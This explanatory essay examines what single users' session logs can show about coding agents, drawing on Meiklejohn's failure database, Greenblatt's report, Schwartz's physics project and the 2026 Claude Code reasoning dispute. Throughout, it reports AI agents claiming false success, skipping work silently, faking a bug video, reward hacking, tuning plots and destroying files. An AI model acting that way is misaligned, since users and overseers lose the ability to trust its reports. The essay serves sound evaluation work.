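# What a single power user's logs can and cannot show about model behaviour

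## What a usage log records and what can be claimed from it

A usage log stores the prompts someone typed into an AI system, the replies they got and the actions the system took for them. Power users, who use these systems far more than most people or for far harder work, sometimes publish accounts of how the systems fail. These accounts are field reports, meaning they describe behaviour in ordinary use rather than in a planned study. A field report may be based on one bad afternoon or on thousands of logged conversations. Either way, readers have to work out how much they can learn from it about the AI model, and how much about the user, the task or the software between the user and the model.

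*Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes one such afternoon. Meiklejohn was building Zabriskie, a social app for live music, mostly with a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself. In early May 2026, the agent finished redesigning the app's festival pages. The code compiled, 543 automated tests passed and none failed, and the screenshots looked fine. Meiklejohn accepted the change and opened the live site. The banner was a solid black rectangle, the cards on the index page did not respond to clicks, and half the page did not match the design. He spent the next hour reporting the faults in five messages, each sent after the agent had declared the previous fix complete.

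### The parts of the system

"The agent" in that story includes both a model and a harness. The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and limits, and the model cannot open a file or run a test without it. Claude Code, the tool Meiklejohn used, is a harness. Anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and harness together, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The model also receives a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the provider or developer gives it before the user's first message.

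Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI offers levels from "none" to "max", but the available levels and the default vary by model. A report that gives only a model's name therefore leaves out a setting that affects the quality of the answers.

A session is one continuous run of work or conversation. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues divide each session into requests, which are tasks the user sets, and each request into steps. A step is a single call to the model plus any tool calls that follow from it. Their dataset contains 4,265 sessions from 43 developers. The median session had one request and 25 tool calls, but one in a hundred had 137 requests or more.

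### What the log holds and what it lacks

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both save a log of each session by default. According to Zhu and colleagues, the logs contain the user's messages, the visible replies, every tool call with its arguments and results, the model's name, and a timestamp on each event. Anthropic explains in its documentation that anything that passes through a tool in Claude Code goes into the file. The file can also hold the system prompt, the tool definitions and the request parameters.

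For the festival redesign, a log of this kind would let an outsider confirm that the agent ran the tests and that 543 of them passed. It would contain nothing about a black rectangle until Meiklejohn typed his complaint. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. In its example, an agent tells a customer that a flight is booked, and the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding-agent sessions on the code-hosting site GitHub, deals with this by including the code that the agent submitted as a second record alongside each session's log.

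Much of the model's reasoning is also missing, because companies withhold the long working text that current models often generate before they answer. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw text. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on recent models the field is empty unless they ask for the summary. OpenAI also withholds its models' reasoning text. Older or different tools may save more. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions from volunteers, includes reasoning traces for more than 6,600 of them. But nobody can tell from a typical current log whether the agent had any sign that the cards were dead when it announced that it had finished.

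A usage log can omit even the agent's instructions. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of automated agent runs on GitHub, includes logs that record the location and size of the prompt file but not its text. In one of these runs, the harness blocked a command, and the agent switched to another approach and then reported that it had published its summary. Without the prompt, a reader cannot tell whether the instructions allowed the second approach.

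A usage log also records only part of what the user does. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions for breakdowns that were visible because a developer corrected the agent or objected. The chat log misses cases where developers silently reject output or fix the code themselves in another window. In about 91% of the 16,118 breakdowns found, the conversation did not show whether anyone had resolved the problem.

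A log on the user's machine records the name of the model that the harness requested, but it generally doesn't record what the provider changed on its servers. Some server behaviour is hard to spot in the log. For instance, if a developer switches the thinking setting partway through a reply, Anthropic's servers turn thinking off for that request without returning an error, and the developer has to notice that the thinking blocks are missing.

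One person's log contains only that person's results. Providers have telemetry, which is usage data that covers many users but tends to contain little detail about each. According to Anthropic's *Data policies*, Claude Code's telemetry covers measures such as speed, reliability and patterns of use, and leaves out code and file paths. Users who file a bug report also send their full conversation.

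### Four kinds of claim

A commuter's diary of late buses illustrates three statistical ideas that help here. The denominator is the total from which a count is drawn. Twelve late buses in March would be terrible service if there were twenty buses in all, but fairly good if there were two hundred. A selection effect is a distortion that occurs because some cases are more likely than others to be seen, kept or published. The diary has this problem because the commuter records only late buses and travels only at rush hour. A confound is something that changed along with the suspected cause and could explain the result instead. If a new bus company took over in the same week that roadworks began, the diary cannot show which caused the delays.

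These problems affect some claims about a model much more than others. An existence claim, that a behaviour happens at all, is the easiest to support because one well-documented case is enough. For the festival redesign, the documentation would need to include the agent's closing message, the exact version of the code it referred to, and evidence that the faults were already in that version. Meiklejohn's account supplies much of this. He traced the black banner to an invalid colour code and the unresponsive cards to a reused component that dropped the click action. Someone else could check both findings if they had the log and the code.

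An agent's report of its own work has to be checked independently. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a case from 2025 in which Luu asked Codex which code change had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change, reported that a test had confirmed it, and produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and discovered that the video came from an artificial browser environment set up to fake the failure. Someone skimming the log for the agent's conclusions would have wrongly counted this case as a success.

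An existence claim can also go beyond the evidence. A log and a copy of the site can establish that the agent reported success and that the site was broken, but the festival incident does not support the much stronger claim that the agent knew the site was broken.

A rate claim is a claim about how often a behaviour happens in a stated population of uses. Meiklejohn keeps a database of notable agent failures, with 22 entries for the first week of his two-week survey and 34 for the second. In 11 of the first week's entries and 16 of the second's, the agent had claimed that something worked and the user found that it did not. That is 27 of the 56 logged failures, or about half. He gives no total for the tasks the agent attempted, so the share of tasks affected is unknown. False reports of success would have affected 45% of tasks if there were 60 in those two weeks, but 4.5% if there were 600.

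The failure count is also uncertain, because some failures go unnoticed. In an earlier post, *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (2026), Meiklejohn recalls asking the agent to find map coordinates for every concert venue. The job looked done until he investigated a different fault and found that 204 of 684 scheduled shows had no coordinates. A usable failure rate would require a count of all tasks, a definition of failure that does not depend on the user's mood, and a check of at least a sample of the work that nobody complained about.

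Even in a large dataset, the meaning of a percentage depends on its denominator. Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate reports by the agent on its own work made up 22.58% of the breakdowns they examined, not of all sessions. That share rose over the period they studied, while the number of breakdowns per user message fell. The rising share alone therefore does not show that agents misreported their work more often.

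A comparison claim is a claim that behaviour differs between two periods, models or settings. The rise in Meiklejohn's count from 22 incidents to 34 could reflect a decline in quality, but he was also using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, in the second week. He added 52 automated checks over the fortnight, and may have given the agent more work or logged its mistakes more diligently. He also writes that the pattern of failure was consistent across four model configurations. This is decent evidence that the problem is not peculiar to one version, but little evidence about whether one version is worse than another, since he does not break the counts down by configuration. To compare versions, he would need similar tasks, the same settings and separate totals for each.

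Chance also limits what a log can show, and power users can underrate it. One success last month and one failure today are poor evidence that a model has got worse, because agents behave differently from one run to the next. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time, whose chance of passing three attempts in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. By the same arithmetic, two independent attempts by that agent will have different outcomes 37.5% of the time, even if the agent hasn't changed.

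Claims about what caused a behaviour are the hardest to support. Meiklejohn knows what turned the banner black, but not why the agent declared the page finished. His explanation is that the agent does the least work needed to claim success. That may be right, but the test suite evidently had no check that failed when the cards stopped responding, and the instructions or the effort setting could also have contributed.

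The apparent cause of an incident can be wrong. *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything*, from the newsletter Push to Prod, describes an agent that hit its limit on turns and, when resumed, reported success on a code branch that contained no changes. The article attributes the false report mainly to the harness, although the incident looks like the same failure as Meiklejohn's, or a more blatant one. The agent was under a standing rule not to save work to the branch until the tests passed, so the first run had saved nothing there. The resumed run then started from a clean copy of the code and a to-do list that was almost complete. Resuming also overwrote the first run's logs, destroying much of the evidence.

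An agent's explanation of its own behaviour does not establish the cause. Meiklejohn suspects that Claude Code drops its rules when it perceives urgency, partly because the agent gave that reason when he asked. But the model generated that answer after the event, and it could be accurate or merely plausible. He also traced one outage in the same series to duplicate records introduced by a different AI tool, Cursor. A fair test of the urgency idea would be to replay the same task under controlled conditions, with and without the urgent wording, enough times to distinguish an effect from chance.

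Researchers with thousands of sessions face the same limit. Tang and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that labels transcripts, to assign causes to the breakdowns. The judge could not determine the cause in 26.85% of all cases. That share rose to 48.17% in cases where the agent had misreported its own work, the kind of failure Meiklejohn complains about most.

### Who acts on these reports

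In a guide for teams that build agents, Anthropic advises turning the failures users report into test cases, and considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start. It also warns that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. People also draw on heavy users' experience in public debate, as in Ryan Greenblatt's first-person report of model misbehaviour and the 2026 dispute over one team's Claude Code logs.

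Part of the reason is that better evidence is often unavailable. Zhu and colleagues point out that a typical benchmark task corresponds to a single request among the many in a real project. Public datasets of real use also have gaps. Zhu and colleagues removed the text of prompts and tool results from theirs to protect privacy. *SWE-chat* keeps the text, but the developers it covers chose to take part and may not resemble other users. The only full record of a project that took months of difficult work may be on the developer's own disk.

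Claude Code deletes session logs after 30 days by default. Willison (2025), a software developer who had accumulated 379 megabytes of them, called this "nasty" and published a setting that delays deletion for 274 years.

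## First-person reports of model misbehaviour and how their examples are selected

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* in April 2026. In his experience, current models often exaggerate what they have done, stop before the work is complete, and cheat on difficult tasks without saying so. He was disputing the view, which he found common among AI company employees, that these models genuinely try to do what people ask. He drew mostly on his own work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and partly on what other users had told him.

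His evidence consists of anecdotes and a few rough percentages, with no counts from a log. But he describes his working conditions in enough detail for readers to judge where the percentages might apply.

### Greenblatt's work and the failures he saw

Greenblatt often gave the models very difficult tasks whose results no program could easily check, and many were not ordinary software engineering. He also ran agents for long periods without a human watching each step. These agents ran inside an orchestrator, a harness in which a planning agent divides up a large project and starts other agents to carry out the parts.

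In one smaller project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper on the "reversal curse", the tendency of a model that has learned "A is B" to fail at "B is A", and then to test some variations. He used Claude Code with its default instructions and told the model to work on its own and be thorough. The model often skipped substantial parts of the work and did not mention this in its final report. In his experience, models tended to skip parts that were harder or that they were more likely to get wrong.

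These early stops mostly came as Opus 4.5 neared the end of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Its window held 200,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Opus 4.6 had a window of a million, and the stops tended to start at around 500,000 to 700,000. Greenblatt instructed the model to overcome its bias towards stopping, but it often ignored him. When he added a checklist, the model cited time limits that did not exist. Eventually he had the harness refuse to end a session until the model output a set sentence saying it had completed the checklist. Sometimes the model output the sentence without having completed the checklist. Greenblatt calls that statement "clearly a lie", although he also writes that he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way.

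In other cases the model did not report a problem. An agent setting up new development machines ran a script that returned errors, then reported to Greenblatt that the job was done. He discovered the problem when he tried to use the machines. On another occasion he asked for a set of questions that each needed several steps of reasoning, and the first version revealed the answer to one of the steps. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neat sample without mentioning the fault. It identified the fault immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

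Greenblatt's most detailed anecdote is about refactoring, which means restructuring existing code. He wanted Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous ("async"), so that it could work on one job while waiting on another. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote a plan that covered these changes and called for testing. It then added async versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed.

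In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked how things worked, it did not mention the missing parts. He then asked directly whether it had implemented the refactor, and it replied that it had not. He told it to remove the old versions and convert everything, but it left part of the job undone, again without saying so, and he had to prompt it several more times.

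The incident is good evidence that the behaviour can occur, but Greenblatt acknowledges that his explanation is a guess. He suggests that the model may have avoided changing existing tests because training had punished such changes as cheating.

He saw more outright cheating from Opus 4.6. He calls this reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In one case he had several agents working separately to raise the same score, and he asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach blatantly cheated, but the merging model did not flag it. The model confirmed the cheating as soon as he asked, but by then he had wasted time having the combined version tuned.

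Greenblatt reports that Opus 4.6 cheated "well over 50%" of the time on some sets of tasks. These tasks were very hard, had no clean automatic scoring, and offered a way to cheat that was close to legitimate work and that the instructions did not rule out. For instance, someone building a software exploit may sensibly simulate one part of the attack while working on another, but models sometimes presented a mostly simulated attack as a full success. Greenblatt says he is unsure how broadly the figure applies, and he does not give the number of runs behind it.

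Greenblatt thinks he saw more cheating when he used methods such as running a task several times and keeping the best result, so some of the cheating could come from how he chose among attempts. If a model cheats on one attempt in ten, and those attempts always look best, then the best-looking of ten attempts will involve cheating 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A reader who hears that a model "cheats half the time" needs to know whether that means half of all attempts or half of the results the user kept.

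Greenblatt is cautious about comparing the two models because he began to set more of the kind of tasks that models cheat on at around the time Opus 4.6 came out. He thinks Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete, but attributes most of the improvement to its larger context window.

He also warns that his usage probably makes these failures more common and more visible, and he expects people who work closely with a model on typical software tasks to see them much less. This complicates his complaint that Anthropic's system cards, the company's reports on its tests of new models, led him to expect much better behaviour. He attributes part of the gap to his unusual usage and part to Anthropic's reliance on its own metrics and its staff's experience. Commercial incentives or other biases might explain the rest.

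Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that by April 2027 the problem would shrink greatly, or at least stop being one of the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about the answer. Both forecasts concern tasks as hard for the models of 2027 as his were for the models of 2026, so rerunning his old tasks would not settle them. Similarly, a user who always works at the limit of what models can do may keep seeing frequent failures even as models improve.

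### Other users' accounts

Greenblatt also posted *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and it drew a long thread of replies there. Several commenters had seen the same failures. One reported that, several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something and then dismissed the newly failing test as a "pre-existing failure", almost always without having checked whether the test had failed before. The same person had never seen it complete a refactor when more than about 100 places in the code used the old function, which is close to Greenblatt's async story. A commenter who runs an AI security company described a related problem in which a model that scans code and finds nothing wrong tends to report something anyway, such as that a page loads Google Analytics.

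These replies make it less likely that the failures are peculiar to Greenblatt's set-up. They are much weaker evidence of how often the failures happen, because people who recognise a complaint have more reason to reply. One user in the thread had tried Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released a few days after the essay, and found it better on some of these points, particularly the tendency to solve only part of a problem.

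Another commenter linked to *Vibe physics* (2026), in which Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, describes supervising Opus 4.5 through a calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of debris produced when electrons and positrons collide. The aim was to correct the prediction at one point in the C-parameter's distribution where the standard approximations break down. Schwartz chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step. All the leading models had failed when he asked for the whole paper in one prompt, so he had three of them draw up a plan of 102 tasks and took Opus 4.5 through it in Claude Code using only text prompts.

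After 7 of the 14 tasks in the opening stage, the model wrote that it was ready for the next stage. By the end of the third day it had produced a 20-page draft, which soon looked professional. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that the model had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. A later plot had excellent-looking uncertainty bands, but the model had dropped one source of uncertainty as too large and smoothed the curve. It also reported checks that it had not made. The formula on which the whole paper depended was wrong because the model had copied something from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to establish that. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations, but still found a few places where all three models had missed terms.

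Even so, Schwartz had a finished paper after two weeks and 110 drafts, and he considers it a valuable contribution to the field. He estimates that it would have taken him three to five months without AI. His account appeared as a guest post on Anthropic's website, with a summary that emphasises the speed and the result. The commenter on LessWrong quoted the passage about faked results. Both are fair uses of the account, but someone who read only the excerpt would not learn that the paper was good.

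Some users have compiled lists of model errors. Yiqin Fu, in *Opus 4.6's Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild* (2026), describes two errors noticed within a week. In one, the model was comparing two deals between parties A and B. Under one deal, B paid A a lump sum and owed nothing later; under the other, the two shared revenue. The model wrote that without revenue sharing A would bear all the risk of poor sales, when in fact B would. In the other, Fu had told the model to review a draft on A's behalf. The model correctly noted that the draft placed a liability on A that belonged to B, but then warned that fixing this would hurt A. Readers can confirm both errors from the description alone, so the examples are strong evidence that such errors occur. Fu does not say how many answers were free of them.

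*A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification* (Beyer, 2026) sorts errors into 22 patterns, based on more than 660 hours of work with Claude, mostly legal research, over at least 80 sessions. In one pattern, Prior Decay, the model gradually stops following rules that the user set early in a conversation. In another, Verification-Induced Fabrication, a model that is supposed to check its work confirms it without rechecking.

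Beyer borrowed two of the 22 patterns from an existing taxonomy, and another is a placeholder for errors that fit nowhere else. The table leaves out Retrospective Coherence Bias, in which a model invents a plausible justification for a mistake after the fact, although Beyer treats it as the pattern with the widest implications. This bias may also affect the catalogue, because Beyer often identified errors by asking Claude what type of mistake it had made.

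Beyer acknowledges that patterns from a single collaboration may not replicate in other fields. The catalogue could still be useful as a list of things to watch for. It can't be used to compare how common the errors are, because each pattern gets one row in the table, whether it occurred twice or every day.

### Missing behaviours and disputed causes

The most detailed reply to Greenblatt came from a researcher at an AI company, probably Sam Marks. Another commenter on LessWrong refers to the researcher as Sam, and Marks is the only Sam Greenblatt thanks for comments on the essay. The researcher accepted Greenblatt's observations and somewhat raised their own estimate of how common such failures are. But they added that Greenblatt's way of using models brings out these failures more reliably than most uses do.

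The researcher's main objection concerned what the essay left out. A few years ago, many people in AI safety thought that models as capable as these might do much worse things. The reply lists five that the researcher does not see in current models:

- training-gaming, which means working out how training assigns rewards and acting to collect them
- pursuing harmful goals persistently in many different contexts
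- scheming, which means strategically subverting training, audits or other oversight
- strategically covering up mistakes
- covertly trying to influence the world beyond the task at hand.

The researcher counts the absence of these behaviours as good news. According to the reply, people in the field treat each new failure as a bad sign but give no credit for failures that never appeared.

That is a fair criticism of most field reports, but one person's experience is weak evidence that something never happens. Someone with 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of never seeing a behaviour that occurs in one session in 10,000. Greenblatt agreed with the researcher about harmful goals, scheming and covert influence. He was less sure about training-gaming, and not confident that anyone would know if models were covering up mistakes at a very low rate. When another commenter brought up Claude Mythos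 Preview, an Anthropic model, the researcher conceded that early versions had, in rare cases, taken steps to conceal mistakes, but believed the final version no longer did.

Participants in the thread also disagree about causes. Greenblatt calls the general tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it mainly to training. One reply explains that training can favour one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their results apart. On tasks that are hard to check, looking successful earns the same reward as being successful and takes less effort, so training will tend to produce models that aim to look successful. Greenblatt does not think this amounts to coherent harmful goals or deliberate sabotage. Another commenter thought he was understating the case, and that the models could simply be doing whatever training would have rewarded.

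Others thought that many of the failures were partly due to limits in capability (what a model is able to do) rather than alignment (what it tries to do). One warned that a model that tries hard and makes innocent mistakes could be the more serious danger, because its errors would be harder to notice. Greenblatt writes that the distinction is unclear for many of his examples. Both explanations predict trouble on his tasks, since many were both very difficult and hard to check. A better test would compare tasks of equal difficulty, some easy to check and some not.

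Greenblatt's best evidence against a pure capability explanation is that the models often acknowledged a fault when he asked. A model that can name the flaw in a dataset on request was evidently able to find it, though the question itself may be a hint. Greenblatt recalls once asking a model to look for issues in something that had none, and it repeatedly asked him where the issue was. He could separate the two possibilities by asking the same question about finished and unfinished work and counting how often the model reported a fault that did not exist.

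Greenblatt writes that he would consider a human colleague who behaved like these models pathologically dishonest. A commenter replied that this confuses two kinds of frequency. In the commenter's view, one person who repeatedly behaves this way is dishonest, but a manager who sees 100 junior staff each make the same mistake once, and learn from it, would not call them all pathological. Sessions with a model resemble both cases, because the same model runs every time but usually starts with no memory of the user's earlier corrections unless the harness supplies it.

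### From first use to publication

Before a failure appears in a field report, someone has to become a power user, set the task, notice what went wrong, keep a record and decide to publish it. Each step can raise or lower the failure rate readers infer.

People who find a model useless for their work are likely to give up on it. Those who stay have probably had better results, which lowers the failure rate among heavy users. Other reasons for heavy use raise it. Greenblatt works on AI safety, so he has professional reasons to push models to their limits and watch for misbehaviour. Beyer had no experience of AI before needing help with several related lawsuits, and then used it for hundreds of hours. Beyer calls this sort of exposure "a life circumstance". It is hard to say whether this selection step raises or lowers the rate overall without also asking the people who quit.

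The choice of tasks usually raises the rate of misbehaviour, often by a lot. Greenblatt's work is the clearest example, but even Schwartz's relatively tame problem was far harder than most of what people ask of a chatbot. Schwartz deliberately limited the difficulty by choosing a project at the level of a second-year graduate student, with established methods and a clear goal, rather than the kind of open-ended problem he gives to more advanced students.

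Failures that users don't notice lower the measured rate, even in large collections of logs. How users check the work also affects which kinds of failure they report. Fu had built agents to check the model's work for completeness and factual accuracy, such as whether a quotation existed, but not for logic, so nobody knows how many other errors of reasoning the agents missed. Greenblatt also used AI reviewers, and found that they were much more likely to miss cheating when he didn't tell them what type to look for. His reports of cheating may therefore favour the types he had already thought of.

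Experts will tend to report a higher failure rate than novices for the same output, and the higher rate is closer to the truth. Schwartz knew how to construct an uncertainty band properly and could see that the model had not done so. A less expert user might have put the plot in a paper and reported no failure. Users also sometimes inflate the reported failure rate by blaming a model for their own unclear instructions, and Greenblatt concedes that his communication was confusing in the case of the missing issue.

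Record-keeping tends to raise the apparent rate of misbehaviour, because users have more reason to save a session that went wrong than one that went smoothly. A collection of failures, such as Meiklejohn's database of notable incidents, also doesn't record the total number of sessions, so it can't give a failure rate. Minor failures can be missing too, because users forget them or don't bother to write them down. That lowers the count and makes the recorded failures look more severe than the typical one. Estimates from memory have similar problems. If Greenblatt remembered the cheating runs better than the honest ones, his figure of well over 50% could be too high even for the tasks he had in mind.

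Publication usually raises the rate of misbehaviour among reported examples further, because an agent that did what its user asked is less newsworthy. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, describes a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to review and fix. Claude said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. *Fortune* heard this from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was describing someone else's experience. Users whose agents opened all 80 files would have had no such failure to tell him about. The article does not give the model version or the exact instructions.

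The article also collects complaints from other developers, including one who lost almost all the files on his Mac and another who lost a production database. OpenAI, whose model was involved in both cases, acknowledged the problems. But with so many users, a reporter looking for examples of a failure will probably find some, whether it affects one user in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

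Failures can go unpublished because logs may contain a company's code or a client's secrets. Greenblatt redacted part of the one edit he showed. Publishers also influence which accounts appear. Anthropic hosted Schwartz's account of a project that ended in a finished paper, and it would have had less reason to host an account of two wasted weeks.

### How the mix of tasks changes the rate

Suppose that a user noticed, saved and published every failure, along with the number of tasks attempted. The resulting rate could still be very different from the rate for the public. To take invented figures, imagine a model that fails on 50% of hard tasks and 0.5% of all others. Hard tasks make up 60% of one power user's work, but only 2% of the work of all users together. For every 1,000 tasks, the expected results are:

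| | Power user | All users |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 600 | 20 |
| Failures on hard tasks | 300 | 10 |
| Other tasks | 400 | 980 |
| Failures on other tasks | 2 | 4.9 |
| Total failures | 302 | 14.9 |
| Failure rate | 30.2% | 1.49% |

The power user could truthfully report a failure rate of about 30%, and the company could truthfully report about 1.5% for the same model. If both gave separate rates for hard tasks and other tasks, their figures would agree. A rate for a clearly described kind of task is therefore more useful to other people than a single overall rate. Greenblatt's figure for cheating is at least an attempt at such a rate.

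The average for all users can also mislead. Someone planning a project like Greenblatt's needs the 50% figure, and would be badly unprepared if they read only the 1.5% average. In this example, hard tasks make up 2% of all users' work but account for about two-thirds of the failures. If people also have the most at stake on those tasks, the average understates the harm.

Real tasks do not divide neatly into easy and hard. A power user's hard tasks may be harder than anyone else's, in which case the 50% figure would be too high even for the 2% of ordinary work that counts as hard. Greenblatt's worst results came from tasks that were difficult, lacked automatic scoring and allowed a tempting shortcut, and few users may set tasks with all three features.

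A change in the mix of tasks can make a better model look worse. Suppose a new version fails on 40% of hard tasks instead of 50%, and performs the same as before on the others. The power user is impressed and raises the share of hard tasks in their work from 60% to 90%. That user's failure rate rises from 30.2% to about 36%, while the rate for all users, whose mix has not changed, falls from 1.49% to 1.29%. Greenblatt's work shifted towards tasks that invite cheating when he moved to Opus 4.6. He saw more cheating than with Opus 4.5, but he could have seen the same increase even if the new model was no more likely to cheat on any given task.

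## Behaviour counted in one team's logs: the Claude Code dispute of 2026

Greenblatt gave no counts from a log, but a user who saves every session can count the dull ones as well as the memorable ones and compare one month with the next. The best-known attempt to do this appeared in early April 2026 as issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub issue tracker.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed the issue. She wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering" and supported this with statistics from thousands of saved sessions. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, a LinkedIn post tied the GitHub account to her. Screenshots spread on X from 11 April, and VentureBeat observed that they gave people who already thought Claude was getting worse something more concrete than their own frustration.

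The logs belonged to Ben Vanik, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, described the analysis as Laurenzo's. Vanik posted the full text of the analysis as benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude had produced it from "my extensive data". The files came from the folder where Claude Code saves a user's sessions, and the text refers to a single user called Ben. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits Laurenzo with filing the issue and Vanik with the data analysis. The logs therefore cover one person's work, although he ran enough agents to make up a small team.

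### What Vanik counted

Vanik was writing low-level software, much of it for IREE, an open-source project that compiles machine-learning models to run on different chips. His agents followed more than 5,000 words of standing instructions and often worked for half an hour or longer without supervision. The data run from 30 January to 1 April 2026 and cover 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls.

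Vanik's main measure was reads per edit, the number of times the agent opened a file divided by the number of times it changed one. The agent made 6.6 reads per edit from 30 January to 12 February, his "good" period. The figure fell to 2.8 from 13 February to 7 March, and to 2.0 from 8 to 23 March, his "degraded" period. He concluded that the agent had largely stopped studying code before changing it. The share of edits to files the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2% in the good period to 33.7% in the degraded one.

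He also tried to measure how much the model reasoned. His logs originally contained readable text for each thinking block, the reasoning that the model generates before a reply or an action. This text began to disappear on 5 March, and from 12 March no block had any. But each block still had a signature, a string of characters in a separate field. In 7,146 blocks that had both, the signature's length closely followed the text's, with a Pearson correlation of 0.971 (1 is a perfect positive linear relationship).

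This let Vanik estimate the length of text he could not see. His figures imply about 2.65 characters of signature for each character of text, so a signature of 1,560 characters corresponds to an estimated 589 characters of reasoning. By this method, the median block fell 67%, from about 2,200 characters between 30 January and 8 February to about 720 in late February. It was about 560 characters in the first days of March and about 600 after the text had disappeared completely.

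Vanik interrupted the agent 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the good period and 5.9 times in the degraded one. Signs of frustration appeared in 5.8% of his prompts before 8 March and 9.8% after. He had written a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent tries to finish. If the agent's last message contained a phrase such as "good stopping point" or "not caused by my changes", the script instructed it to keep working. The hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before.

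According to the analysis, the model needs long reasoning for this kind of work, and Anthropic cut the reasoning and then hid the evidence. It also suggests that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to server load.

### Anthropic's two explanations

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the GitHub page as bcherny and copied his answer to the forum Hacker News. He wrote that hiding the text changed only the display, and that the model still reasoned as before. The change also made replies faster, because Anthropic no longer had to generate the summaries that users had been reading. He suspected that Claude had mistaken missing text for missing reasoning when it analysed the files.

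That objection does not apply to the signature estimate, which does not use the text. Cherny did not dispute the 67% fall and offered two changes that might have contributed to it. On 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model sets the length of its reasoning instead of following a fixed budget. On 3 March, the default reasoning effort dropped to medium. Cherny described both as February changes, but the second came too late to explain a fall in late February.

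Cherny closed the issue and told a user who questioned this that it looked like "a fairly clear default effort issue". Another user then sent him records of five sessions, and Cherny found that they had used high effort on every request, so the default was not to blame. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning off adaptive thinking. The user did and soon reported more bad results, although someone else in the thread said it made a huge difference.

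On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gave a fuller explanation, attributing the complaints to three separate changes in its products. The first was the lower default effort, which the company dated to 4 March rather than 3 March. Anthropic had lowered it because high effort sometimes caused delays so long that the program seemed frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic had reversed the change on 7 April, and in the update called it "the wrong tradeoff".

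The second was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. But the software kept clearing it on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. As the model lost more of the record of what it had been trying to do, users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

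The third change, made on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer and most final responses to 100 or fewer. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

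Anthropic did not mention adaptive thinking in the postmortem, even though Cherny had suggested it as the cause of one user's bad sessions. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which shares its title with the postmortem, Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" and that the models themselves were not to blame. This is a fair summary of the postmortem, but the postmortem confirms little of Vanik's analysis.

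### Whether the behaviour changed

Differences in skill and coding standards are less of a problem when comparing one person's logs before and after than when comparing different people. Vanik's skill and standards probably changed little in nine weeks, so they are unlikely to explain a large difference, but the comparison does not rule out other confounds.

The agent in his logs did make fewer reads per edit, and a few unusual days at the start can't explain the whole fall. His first weekly figure, 21.8, is extreme and covers only the last three days of that week. Without those days, the ratio for the good period would be around 6, and the drop to 2.0 would still be about two-thirds.

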